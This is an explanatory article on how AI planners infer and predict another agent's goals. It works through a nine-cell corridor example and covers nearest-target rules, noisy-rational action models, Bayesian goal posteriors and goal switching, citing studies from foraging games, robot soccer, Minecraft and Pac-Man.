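# How an AI planner infers what another agent wants, and how reliable its predictions are

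## Goals, behaviour models and planners

A planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes. If it shares its environment with another agent (a person, a robot or another program), those outcomes depend partly on what that agent does, so the planner needs to predict that too. A common way to do this is to assume the other agent has a goal, infer what it is, and expect actions that would advance it. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) trace the broader practice of modelling other agents back to the beginnings of game theory. Their examples of its use include poker programs, simulated robot soccer, tutoring software and self-driving cars.

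### Gridworlds and Markov decision processes

Much of the research on such forecasts uses very small artificial worlds, such as gridworlds. A gridworld is a board of cells. An agent occupies one cell and can move to a neighbouring one at each time step. Some cells may hold walls, and others hold objects that the agent may want to reach. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network to predict how agents behave in gridworlds, which they chose because they are simple and easy to control. In a simulation, researchers set the agents' goals, so they can check a program's inferences against them. Records of human behaviour come without labels for beliefs and desires, as Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, so it is hard to tell whether a program has recovered them or has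 only learned a pattern that correlates with them.

A simple example illustrates most of the problem. A corridor has nine cells, numbered 0 to 8, with an apple in cell 0 and a pear in cell 8. Agent B, the observed agent, stands in cell 3 and will take one fruit and stop. Agent A, the planning agent, wants the fruit that B leaves. A can watch B's moves but cannot see B's goal, so it has to infer the goal. A's planner predicts B's actions and chooses A's own.

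The state of this world is a full description of it at one moment, which here means where A and B stand and which fruit remains. An action is a move an agent can make, such as a step to the left. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a problem with a single decision-maker. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. A reward is a number that the agent tries to accumulate. In a maze, for instance, a designer can subtract one point for every step the agent takes before it gets out, so the best plan is to escape quickly.

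"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

A goal is a state of the world that an agent is trying to reach now, such as B being at the apple. A reward function, which scores states or actions with numbers, can hold more than that: it can register that B likes pears somewhat better than apples and also dislikes walking. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a policy π, starting from a state *s*, is the total reward that an agent following it can expect:

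$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

The *R* terms are the rewards at successive time steps after time *t*. 𝔼 is the average over all chance outcomes when the agent follows π, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that reduces later rewards more.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the formula with a five-by-five grid in which the agent moves at random and γ is 0.9. Bumping into the edge loses the agent one point. Any move out of one special cell earns 10 points and puts the agent at the bottom edge; any move out of another earns 5 and puts it nearer the middle. The 10-point cell has a value of only 8.8, because the agent will probably bump into the edge soon after leaving it. The 5-point cell has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its immediate reward, because the agent has a fair chance of reaching a special cell again.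 An agent with a better policy would earn more from both cells, and a planner tries to find such a policy, or at least a good next action.

### Why a second agent makes planning hard

As it stands, A's problem in the corridor is a stochastic game rather than an MDP, because B changes the state too. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines a stochastic game as one in which every agent picks an action at each step, their combined actions set the probability of each next state, and each agent receives its own reward. An MDP is a stochastic game with one agent. One of the book's examples is a foraging grid whose state lists the position of every agent and item, and whether each item has been collected.

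A's value formula must also average over B's moves, but A cannot compute this average because it does not know B's policy. If A knew the policy and B kept to it, A could treat B as part of the environment and would be back in an ordinary MDP. The positions of the agents and the fruit are not enough of a state for this purpose, because B's next step also depends on its goal, which is the fruit it is after. A's description of the world does not include that goal, so B's earlier steps remain relevant because they carry information about it.

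A could learn how the world usually changes, including through B's influence, without forecasting B in particular. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the drawback is that partners alter what happens next and simple prediction treats those alterations as noise, which makes the world seem unstable.

A planner can also assume that the other agent will make the most damaging moves possible, as chess programs traditionally did. Albrecht and colleagues report an early experiment with simplified soccer on a grid, in which this assumption helped against an optimal opponent but led to fewer wins against a weaker one. A program that had learned to play against the most damaging possible opponent won 53.7 per cent of its games against a hand-built program. A program that had learned without that assumption won 76.3 per cent, because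 its play exploited weaknesses in the hand-built opponent. Against an optimal opponent, the first program still won 37.5 per cent of its games, while the second lost every game. The assumption would be odd in the corridor, since B only wants a fruit and has no interest in thwarting A.

### From a behaviour model to a plan

The remaining option is for A to model B. A starts with a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how B's goal and situation produce B's actions. A uses this model to infer B's current goal from B's actions so far, predicts B's next actions from that goal, and plans its own actions around the prediction. When B acts again, A can repeat the inference with the added evidence.

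Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent more loosely, as any function that takes in part of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the agent. The prediction can be a goal, an action or a class of behaviour, such as "defensive". Given a class, the planning agent may simply use a strategy prepared for it. Predicting behaviour from goals takes more work but helps in unfamiliar layouts. If A knows that B wants the pear, A can still predict something about B's path after someone has moved the pear or put up a wall.

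*MindZero* (2026) applies the same sequence to a busier grid. A human player wants to put two coloured blocks together, and picks one up and carries it towards the other. The program has to infer from part of the player's path which two blocks the player wants to put together. In training, it starts by treating the candidate goals as equally likely, and a planner estimates how likely the player's actions would be under each. In a separate set of tests, the program has to infer the goal quickly enough to help while the player is still working.

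### The two halves of a behaviour model

A behaviour model contains two assumptions. The goal-selection rule specifies which goal the observed agent adopts in a given situation, and the goal-pursuit rule specifies how the agent acts to pursue it. In the corridor, A might assume that B wants whichever fruit is closest to B (the nearest-target rule) and walks there by the shortest path.

A can be wrong about B's goal but right about how B pursues goals, or the other way round. Suppose B dislikes apples and walks efficiently to the pear. B is following the goal-pursuit rule, but A has inferred the wrong fruit. If B instead wants the apple but carelessly steps to the right before turning round, A mispredicts the next move despite having inferred the right fruit. In both cases B first moves from cell 3 to cell 4, so A can't tell them apart from that step alone.

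*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with an everyday example of this ambiguity. A woman walking down a street pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have the same goal as before and be pursuing it erratically, or she may have a new goal because she has changed her mind or finished an errand, such as posting a letter.

The model that Baker and colleagues built for agents in mazes keeps these matters apart. On the side of pursuit, every move costs the agent a little until it reaches its goal, diagonal steps cost more than straight ones, and standing still costs as much as a straight step, so the agent has reason to hurry. It chooses the best action only with some probability, which leaves room for slips. On the side of selection, the researchers tried several assumptions: that the agent has one fixed goal, that its goal can change on the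 way, or that it has to pass through a subgoal first. Running such a model backwards, from the moves to the goal behind them, is inverse planning. (Recovering a whole reward function from behaviour is a larger task, inverse reinforcement learning.)

Doering and colleagues simulate pedestrians who first choose a destination and then walk to it. There are 24 places to visit, in six categories. A pedestrian draws a category according to its preferences, then draws a place within that category, excluding any it believes are closed. It then follows a path that is close to the shortest but somewhat noisy. Every place is in fact open, so a pedestrian who stays away from one may dislike it or may falsely believe it is closed. An observer can't tell which from the path alone, because in this design preferences and beliefs affect the path only through the choice of destination. The start of a path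 may not even be enough to identify the destination, so the researchers also give their program earlier walks by the same pedestrian.

Inferring a walker's destination from their path depends on the goal-pursuit rule. Doering and colleagues accept that the path would not be a reliable guide to intention if the walker were strongly irrational or chose misleading routes on purpose.

Models also differ in how much chance they allow. Albrecht and Stone note that a model in which the observed agent always does the same thing after the same history is easier to learn and to plan with. However, such a model cannot represent an agent that randomises deliberately or makes mistakes, as people do. Many early methods also assumed that the observed agent's behaviour was fixed. That assumption would be risky for A if B began to watch A and choose a fruit based on what A did.

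### Theory of mind and the intentional stance

Psychologists call the human version of this skill "theory of mind", a term that comes from a study of chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) said that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because the attributions can be used to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a person struggling to get at bananas, and then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on a single problem, in which someone had to unload cement blocks from a box. Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that Sarah understood what the person was trying to do, but granted that the experiment alone could not settle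 the matter. She might have been completing a familiar sequence, or choosing what she would do in the person's place, which involves attributing a purpose to the person but no particular knowledge.

Psychologists still disagree about how people infer what others think and want. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes three main accounts. In the first, people hold something like a scientific theory of other minds, which they build up and test as children. In the second, called "simulation theory", people run their own reasoning with the other person's beliefs and desires put in. In the third, the ability comes from a specialised module of the brain. A planner that predicts another agent's actions by running its own search with that agent's goal is close to simulation theory, though often a simplified version of it. Baker and colleagues,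 for example, give their agents full knowledge of the maze, so the agents can differ in their goals but not in their beliefs.

In AI, "theory of mind" covers programs that infer the goals, beliefs or other hidden states of agents from what the agents do. The term's scope is vague, and Cuzzolin complains that researchers have built partial models without first defining what they were modelling. *Position* (2024), a critique of tests for large language models, separates "literal" theory of mind, roughly the ability to predict a partner, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to act well with one. In simple games with very simple partners, language models could be good at either and poor at the other. A may therefore predict B's moves correctly and still respond badly.

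None of this requires B to have a mind in any demanding sense. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this with a chess computer in *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971). An opponent could in principle predict the machine's moves from its physical state or its program, but for a good machine both are hopelessly complicated. The opponent does better to ask which move would be most rational, given the machine's goals and its information about the board. Dennett called this the intentional stance. The procedure in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and predict that it will act on them. This works for people nearly all the time, for most mammals, and to a limited extent for thermostats.

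The later essay also defends a bolder thesis, that anything really is a believer if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. Dennett admitted that the thesis had persuaded few people. A planner doesn't need it, because for A's purposes "B wants the pear" is a good description if treating the pear as B's goal predicts B's moves well.

Dennett also noticed that when such a prediction fails, people first suppose that the other party lacked some information or cared about different things, and only then question its rationality. An agent A with the same habit would respond to B's unexpected step to the right by changing its mind about which fruit B wants, while still assuming that B walks sensibly. That will often be the more likely explanation, but the step fits a careless walker heading for the apple equally well.

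## Predicting moves from an assumed goal

The simplest behaviour model that A could use for B combines the nearest-target rule with a walk along a shortest path. It amounts to a short algorithm:

1. Measure the distance from B's present position to each remaining target.
2. Assume that B's goal is the target at the smallest distance.
3. If two or more targets tie, pick one by a fixed order or at random.
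4. Find a shortest path from B to that target and predict its first step.
5. After B has moved, begin again from B's new position.

The first three steps select a goal, which fits in one line:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; d(x_B, g)$$

Here *x*_B is B's position, *g* runs over the remaining targets and *d* is the distance.

This method needs only the current state of the world, so A can predict B's moves as soon as it sees B, before B has moved and without records of similar agents. The drawback is that A ignores anything it could have learned from B's earlier moves.

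In the corridor, B starts in cell 3, three steps from the apple and five from the pear, so A predicts a step to the left. If B wants the apple, all three of A's predictions are right. If B wants the pear, A is wrong at cell 3, has to guess at cell 4, where both fruits are four steps away, and is right from cell 5 onwards. Over one trip to each fruit, A gets 6.5 of the eight moves right on average, or 81 per cent, but it gets the first move right on only one of the two trips. The first move matters most to A, which has to set off towards one end of the corridor itself and loses time if it must turn back, so the average over all moves overstates how useful the rule is.

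The same thing happens with people. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) asked eight people to steer a robot arm towards the farther of two objects on a table. They then ran two prediction methods on the recorded movements. One was the closest-object rule, which they call "amnesic" because it ignores the path so far, and the other used the path. In one plotted example, the closest-object rule settled on the correct object only at the very end of the movement, while the path-based method identified it much earlier. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that the test put the closest-object rule at a disadvantage, because it would usually have been right throughout the movement if people had wanted the nearer object. They estimate that the path-based method would still have predicted better after allowing for this.

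### Variants of the nearest-target rule

Researchers often hand-write rules of this kind to create practice partners for programs that must cope with unfamiliar partners. The greedy predators in the pursuit game, which chase the closest prey, are one example. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) wrote such partners for a grid game called Level-Based Foraging in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*. Every player and every item of food has a whole-number level. A player can move one cell in any of four directions or try to load an item of food in a neighbouring cell. Up to four players can load an item together if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Each of them then earns points equal to that level, and a player loses 0.01 points for every time step without a successful load.

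Albrecht and Ramamoorthy wrote four foragers, H1 to H4, that follow fixed rules. H1 goes to the closest food it can see, even if it can't load it. H3 goes to the closest food it can load by itself. H2 goes to the food nearest the centre of all the players it can see. H4 considers only food that those players could load together, and goes to the item closest to all of them. A forager that sees no food moves in a random direction.

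Later researchers extended the set. *Level Based Foraging*, a documentation page for the POSGGym software library, lists an H5 that picks at random among the visible foods whose level suits all the visible agents. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2021) includes three more foragers, all taken from earlier work by Albrecht and Stone. One goes to the farthest food in view. The other two each choose another player as leader, work out which food the leader would want under a given rule, and go there too.

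These rules can disagree completely. Suppose A and B are both level 1 on a ten-by-ten grid where they can see everything, and A stands five cells east of B. There are four foods around B: a level 2 food two cells north, a level 1 food three cells west, a level 2 food four cells east (next to A), and a level 1 food five cells south.

| Rule for B's goal | Food it selects | B's predicted first step |
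|---|---|---|
| Closest food (H1) | Level 2, north | North |
| Closest food B can load alone (H3) | Level 1, west | West |
| Food nearest the players' centre (H2) | Level 2, east | East |
| Farthest food | Level 1, south | South |
| Random suitable food (H5) | Level 1, west or south | West or south, equally likely |

In the last row, "suitable" means that each player could load the food alone. H1 and H3 are both nearest-target rules that differ only in which foods count as targets. To choose between them, A needs to know whether B takes its own strength into account, which B's position doesn't reveal.

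Under H2, the players' centre depends partly on where A stands, so A can change B's predicted goal by moving. A plan that treats B's goal as fixed would not account for this.

The labels can also mislead anyone who compares results. POSGGym uses the name H4 for a forager that targets, of the foods it can load, the one farthest from the players' centre. In the position above, that forager would step south, while Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's H4 would step east.

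### Allowing for mistakes

All the rules so far, apart from their random choices, predict a single move with complete confidence. Real agents slip, hesitate and take detours, so a planner needs to know how likely the other moves are. The noisy-rational model supplies this by making better actions exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta\, Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, Q_g(s,a')}}$$

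*Q* is the total reward B can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as possible in pursuit of goal *g*. The denominator sums over all available actions so that the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β sets how reliably B chooses the best action.

Suppose each step costs B one point and B wants the apple. From cell 3, a step to the left leads to a total cost of three. A step to the right costs five, because B has to spend one step going out and four coming back. The left step is better by two points, so its probability is:

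$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta}}$$

When β is 0, B moves at random and the probability is 0.5. The probability rises to 0.73 when β is 0.5, to 0.9 when β is about 1.10, and to 0.998 when β is 3. When β is very large, B behaves like the perfect walker in the previous rules.

At a β of 1.10, each extra step that an action adds to the route makes it three times less likely. A wrong turn in the corridor adds two steps, so the odds against it are nine to one. The odds against a blunder that added ten steps would be about 59,000 to one. The model therefore predicts mistakes mostly where they add few steps. This is reasonable for a careless agent but much less so for a misinformed one, which may confidently walk a long way in the wrong direction.

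The meaning of β depends on the scale of the rewards. If the penalty for a step were ten points instead of one, β would have to be ten times smaller to produce the same behaviour. The predicted probabilities also depend on which actions are available. If B can also stand still for the same penalty as a step, as the agents of Baker and colleagues could in their mazes, a β of 1.10 gives 0.69 for left, 0.23 for standing still and 0.08 for right. B goes left much less often than it would without that option, although its goal and its β are the same.

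Uncertainty also grows with the length of the forecast. If B goes the right way with probability 0.9 at each step, it has a 0.73 probability of walking straight to the apple, three steps away, and a 0.59 probability of walking straight to the pear, five steps away. A plan that depends on B's position several steps ahead should allow for this uncertainty even when A has assumed the right goal.

The same exponential can soften the choice of goal. Qian, Kryven and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning*, used a "distance heuristic" that gives every target some probability, with less for the distant ones:

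$$P(g) \propto e^{-\theta\, d(x_B, g)}$$

In the corridor, a θ of 0.5 gives the apple a probability of 0.73 and the pear 0.27. A can now combine the two halves of its behaviour model by averaging over the possible goals:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{g} P(g)\, P(a \mid s, g)$$

With a β of 1.10, B goes left with probability 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. This is a weaker prediction than "B goes left", but it lets A account for the possibility that B wants the pear. Once B has moved, A can replace the distance-based probabilities with a goal posterior, which takes B's moves into account.

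Qian and colleagues compared this heuristic, and two others that extended the path of an actor's wrist, with a full simulation of the actor's body. The actor reached for one of 18 objects on a table, and people watched a video that stopped partway and guessed which object it was. The heuristics matched people's guesses increasingly well as the hand neared its target. Early in the reach, the simulation matched them slightly better in some conditions. The study tested how people predict, so it is only indirect evidence about which method predicts best, but as in the corridor, distance is most informative when the action is nearly over.

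*Defining and Using Ideal Teammate and Opponent Agent Models* (Stone, Riley and Veloso, 2000) is an earlier proposal that measures behaviour against an ideal without using probabilities. It was developed for a simulated robot soccer team, which meets an opponent for one ten-minute game and has little chance to learn its habits. The team's agents instead work out the best that any player could do in the opponent's position. Let *T* be the time at which an action will succeed, and *t* the shortest time in which an ideal opponent could prevent it. The larger *T* − *t* is, the more likely the opponent is to intervene. The agent acts if the difference is below a threshold, which can allow for real players reacting late and needing time to accelerate.

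The margin for a shot at goal is the time the ball needs to reach the point where an ideal goalkeeper would meet it, minus the time the goalkeeper needs to get there. If the ball needs 20 time steps and the goalkeeper five, the margin is 15 and the shot is poor. If the ball needs 12 and the goalkeeper ten, the margin is only two, so a real goalkeeper may well be late. If the margin is negative, even the ideal goalkeeper can't get there in time.

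The attackers decided when to shoot using this margin and a similar estimate of how soon the goalkeeper could steal the ball. Against the researchers' team from the year before, versions with one or both of these calculations scored between 8.6 and 10.6 goals per game, compared with 3.6 for versions that shot from a fixed distance. In one-on-one tests against three kinds of goalkeeper, the attacker with both calculations did consistently better than the others. An attacker with only one sometimes did worse than one that shot from a fixed distance, because a goalkeeper can either block the shot or take the ball first, and each calculation covers only one of these.

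This method works well for judging whether another agent can do something in time. If A stood in cell 6 and only wanted the pear, it would need two steps and B at least five, so A could ignore B's goal. The method is less helpful for predicting whether B will turn left or right, since an ideal walker could do either. Stone and colleagues could leave the goalkeeper's aim out of their calculations because it was not in doubt.

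### Where distance misleads

Walls are the easiest problem to fix. A fruit behind a wall may be two cells away in a straight line but ten cells away by walking around it. *PEANUT* (2022), a navigation method for finding objects that are not yet in view, measures the shortest path around known obstacles because this is a better guide to travel time. But it treats unexplored areas as passable, so an agent that plans this way may set off for a target that looks close on its own map but is unreachable. If B plans this way, A has to measure distances on B's map to predict its moves, and A may not know what B has seen.

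Targets can also differ in value. If B loses a point for each step, then from cell 3 it should prefer the pear once the pear is worth over two points more than the apple. *Using Features at Multiple Temporal and Spatial Resolutions to Predict Human Behavior* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2022) describes such a case from a rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. Players had ten minutes to treat victims in a damaged building. Critically injured victims were worth 30 points, took 15 seconds to treat and died after five minutes. The others were worth ten points and took 7.5 seconds. One player treated the critical victim in a room, left two others behind, and entered a second room that contained only less serious cases. The nearest-target rule predicts that the player goes to the next closest victim. The researchers' neural network, which had a record of the previous room, gave the exit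 the highest probability, 0.43, and the player did leave.

A planner can include value by weighing it against distance. *PEANUT* does this when it chooses where to search, multiplying the probability that the object is at a location by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the path length. An adjustable constant determines how much farther it will travel to reach a more promising location. *Generative modelling of continuous feature foraging reveals probabilistic representations of target distributions* reports that people who collected coloured targets similarly balanced travel distance against a preference for the more common colours, and that they differed in how they did so. A would therefore need to know how B in particular weighs value against distance.

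Another agent may reach the closest target first. Suppose a third agent stands in cell 1, about to take the apple. The rule still predicts that B goes left, although B would arrive too late. H1 and H3 share this defect because neither accounts for the other players.

The nearest-target rule can be wrong when the layout changes after an agent has committed to a target. In a fixed layout, an agent's single nearest target stays the nearest as the agent moves towards it, because each step shortens that distance by one and no other distance by more than one. Suppose B is in cell 6, on its way to the pear, when someone drops a second apple in cell 5. The new apple is one step away and the pear is two, so the rule predicts that B will turn round. B may well carry on, either because it prefers pears or because it has already decided to get the pear.

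An agent that wants several targets may do best to leave the closest one for later. In a version of the corridor extended to 13 cells, B starts in cell 3 and wants to collect fruit from cells 0, 5 and 12. If B always goes to the nearest remaining fruit, it visits cells 5, 0 and 12 in that order and walks 19 steps. If it goes to cell 0 first, it can collect the other two on a single trip to the right and walks only 15. A planner that assumes B always goes to the nearest fruit would mispredict the first step of the shorter route.

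### How accurate distance-based predictions are

Psychologists have measured how well distance predicts which target people choose next when they collect many on a screen. Clarke, Hunt and Hughes (2022), in *A Bayesian Statistical Model Is Able to Predict Target-by-Target Selection Behaviour*, used records of 58 people who clicked on 40 targets of two kinds. Their model gives each remaining target a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from the last one clicked. Other parameters, fitted to each person, account for preferences for one kind of target, for choosing the same kind again, and for continuing in a straight line. The target with the largest weight was the person's next choice 43 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on the person. Random guesses would have been right 11 per cent of the time.

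Nearly all the variation between people came from how strongly they preferred nearby targets. The model's errors also fit some of the weaknesses above. When only a combination of features, such as colour and shape, distinguished the targets from the items to be ignored, many people finished one kind of target before starting on the other. The model's accuracy dropped at about the twentieth target, when they switched. In the trials that the model predicted best, the remaining errors often occurred where a person seemed to be shortening the overall route. Better route planning would probably not have helped with the people whom the model predicted badly, because they tended to take longer routes than the model did.

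*FoMo* (Clarke and Hughes, 2026) tested a newer version on four sets of data, fitting it to the first half of each person's trials and predicting the second half. It predicted between 41 and 54 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 8 to 18 per cent for random guesses. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the newer model draws its guess at random according to the weights, which lowers its score. The worst result came from an experiment that included targets of unequal value, but it also offered the most targets to choose from, so the unequal values may not have caused the low score.

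The newer version adds a preference for absolute directions, such as working from left to right. This raised average accuracy only a little, but for one person accuracy rose from around 30 per cent to over 60. That person had been following a regular pattern, which the distance-based model had treated largely as noise. A low score can therefore mean that A has the wrong rule for B, even if B behaves regularly.

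Moves are easier to predict than targets because an agent has fewer moves to choose from. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Monkey plays Pac-Man with compositional strategies and hierarchical decision-making*, trained two macaques to play a version of Pac-Man, in which a character eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase it. They described the monkeys' play as a blend of six simple strategies, which included going where most of the nearby reward was, heading for the nearest special pellet and avoiding each ghost. A blend with fixed proportions predicted 81 per cent of one monkey's moves and 83 per cent of the other's. When the proportions could change during the game, the figures rose to 91 and 90 per cent.

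The difference was largest after the character had eaten a special pellet, which lets it eat the ghosts for a short time. The fixed blend then predicted only 73 per cent of moves, and the changing blend 96 per cent. The monkeys had switched goals, and the fixed blend could not adjust. However, Yang and colleagues estimated the changing proportions from the same play they were explaining, so those figures measure how well the blend describes the monkeys' behaviour afterwards. A planner would have to detect the switch as it happened, and would probably do worse.

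In the Minecraft missions, Zhang and colleagues predicted which victim or doorway a player was heading for. A network given the player's current area and how much closer the player had come to each candidate over the last six moves was right 63 to 65 per cent of the time. Adding a record of the rooms the player had visited and the victims left in them raised accuracy to between 68 and 72 per cent. The record helped more in predicting which kind of victim the player would treat next, raising accuracy from about 70 per cent to about 89. The history of the mission showed the player's strategy much more clearly than the last few steps did.

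All of these models use more than distance, so the nearest-target rule would probably have scored lower on the same data. The rule may suit some artificial agents better. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy placed a program that knew only the rules H1 to H4 in games with agents that were learning to forage. The program often gave a high probability to H1 or H3 when its partner was a learner, and the researchers concluded that the learners had come to behave much like those two closest-food rules. This shows only that H1 or H3 often fit best among four candidates, which is weaker evidence than a high rate of correct predictions.

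## Inferring the current goal from observed moves

Inverse planning uses B's past actions as evidence of its goal, while the nearest-target rule ignores them. It starts with the probability of each action given each goal, and uses these to calculate the probability of each goal given the observed actions.

Bayes' rule connects the two. There are two ways to calculate the probability that B has a goal *g* and also takes the actions *a*. One starts from the probability of the goal, the other from the probability of the actions:

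$$P(g)\,P(a \mid g) = P(a)\,P(g \mid a)$$

Dividing both sides by *P*(*a*) gives the goal posterior. *P*(*a*) is the same for every goal, so A can leave it out and rescale the results until they add up to one:

$$P(g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid g)\,P(g)$$

*P*(*g*) is the prior, the probability A assigns to goal *g* before B moves. *P*(*a* | *g*) is the likelihood, which comes from the goal-pursuit rule. Each step depends only on B's position and goal, so the likelihood of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

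Suppose A starts by thinking the two fruits are equally likely, and that B steps towards its fruit with probability 0.9, as in the noisy-rational model with a β of 1.10. B steps right, towards the pear. The pear's score is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and the apple's is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. Dividing the pear's score by the sum of the two gives it a probability of 0.90. After a second step right, its probability is 0.988. Each step right multiplies the odds in favour of the pear by nine, and each step left divides them by nine.

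To predict B's next action, A averages over the goals as before, but now weights each by its posterior probability:

$$P(a' \mid a) = \sum_{g} P(a' \mid s, g)\,P(g \mid a)$$

Here *a*′ is the next action and *s* is B's present state. After one step to the right, the probability that B goes right again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. After two steps it is 0.89. The probability can never exceed 0.9, because B sometimes steps the wrong way even when A has inferred its goal correctly.

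### Choosing a prior

Instead of starting with equal priors, A can use the nearest-target rule as its prior and update it as B moves. The distance heuristic with a θ of 0.5 gave the apple a probability of 0.73 and the pear 0.27. One step to the right then raises the pear's probability to 0.77, and two steps raise it to 0.97. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from written descriptions of a scene, uses a similar prior, in which a goal's probability is inversely proportional to the minimum cost of a plan that reaches it. In the corridor, this prior would give the apple 0.625 at the start, and one step to the right would raise the pear to 0.84.

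A has to calculate the prior using distances from B's starting point. If A measured them again after every move, it would count B's approach to the pear twice, and two steps to the right would give the pear a probability of 0.995 instead of 0.97. The prior also has to give every fruit a nonzero probability. If A began certain that B wanted the nearest fruit, the pear's prior would be zero, and no number of steps to the right could raise the pear's probability.

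Over one direct trip to each fruit, the nearest-target rule predicted 6.5 of the eight moves correctly on average. With the goal posterior, A predicts seven correctly, whether it starts with equal priors or with the distance heuristic. The whole gain comes from cell 4, where both fruits are equally distant but B's earlier step reveals its goal. The first move is as hard to predict as before, because B hasn't done anything yet. The gain would be larger in a longer corridor. If the apple were 30 steps away and the pear 50, the nearest-target rule would get the first ten moves of a trip to the pear wrong, while A, starting with equal priors, would have to guess only the first.

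### Goals that change

These calculations assume that B keeps the same goal for the whole trip. If B can change its mind, its older moves are a worse guide than its recent ones. A can allow for this by adding a chance *c* that B switches to the other fruit before each step. If *b* is A's probability for the apple, A first adjusts it for a possible switch:

$$b' = (1-c)\,b + c\,(1-b)$$

It then applies Bayes' rule to the new step as before. Suppose that after watching B take two steps to the left, A gives a probability of 0.988 that B wants the apple, and B now steps to the right. If *c* is 0, this probability falls to 0.90. If *c* is 0.1, the possibility of a switch first lowers it to 0.89, and the new step then lowers it to 0.47.

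| Chance of a switch (*c*) | Apple after one step right | Apple after two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a *c* of 0, A's estimate is steady but slow to change. In a long corridor, B would have to take ten steps to the right to cancel the effect of ten steps to the left. With a *c* of 0.1, A notices a change of mind at once, but it also reacts to slips. If B still wants the apple but takes one careless step, A judges the pear slightly more likely, and B's next step to the left brings the apple back up to 0.89. A may have turned round twice unnecessarily. With a *c* of 0.5, only B's last step counts. The best value depends on how often B changes its goal compared with how often it slips.

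The same problem arises when a person steers a robot and software tries to infer the target so that it can help. In *GUIDER 2.0*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026) point out that a program that assumes the target never changes can keep helping with the first one after the person has switched, while a program that detects switches too readily can alternate between two targets. They trained a neural network to estimate, from the last three seconds of movement, whether the operator has just switched. When evidence for a switch builds up, their program gives the old target less weight.

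On test data, the network detected 96.9 per cent of switches between destinations and 99.1 per cent of switches between objects within half a second. The program improved on the previous version mostly in speed. On an earlier set of 100 trials, it ranked the correct object first at the moment of contact in all 100, compared with 99 for the previous version. In 20 recorded episodes with a real robot, it identified the correct grasp sooner than the previous version in 65 per cent of cases, and 1.73 seconds sooner on average over all 20. The training data came from a simulator in which a language model picked the new targets, so real operators may switch for other reasons.

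*I've Changed My Mind* (2025) uses a stricter test, without a switching probability. A robot has a list of goals and ways to achieve them. It tracks various subsets of the person's actions, because some actions may belong to an abandoned goal. It infers a switch only when none of the subsets fits any goal on the list. This should prevent many false alarms, but it can delay the robot's reaction, because an action that fits both the old and new goals does not count as evidence of a switch.

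### How people infer goals in mazes

In a 2009 study, Baker and colleagues tested which assumptions about goals best explain how people interpret movement. They used 99 animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 cells wide and nine cells high. A wall rose from the bottom edge, in some mazes with a gap in it. The researchers told the 16 participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. Two were in the right-hand corners, and the position of the third varied. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

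The researchers compared the ratings with four models. In M1 the goal is fixed, in M2 it can change after any step, and in M3 the agent may have a subgoal on the way. H is a simple heuristic based only on the last move, in which the goal is whatever the agent has just moved towards. H is mathematically the same as M2 with a goal that can change freely after every step, as in the last row of the table above.

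The models differed most in the mazes with a gap. An agent that walks round the wall has not taken the short way to the lower corner, which suggests that it is heading for the upper one. Its next few moves fit both corners equally well, but the participants still rated the upper corner nearly twice as likely. M1, M2 and M3 also rated it more likely because they use the whole path, while H rated the two corners about equal. In some animations the agent then turned towards the lower corner, and the participants changed their minds immediately. The predictions of M2 and H also switched immediately, while M3's shifted only weakly towards the lower corner and M1's still favoured the upper one.

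Under M1, a detour can only be a careless move. M1 therefore fitted the ratings best with a β of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for M2. A low β makes every move weaker evidence of the goal, so M1's inferences could still be revised only because each move had less effect on them.

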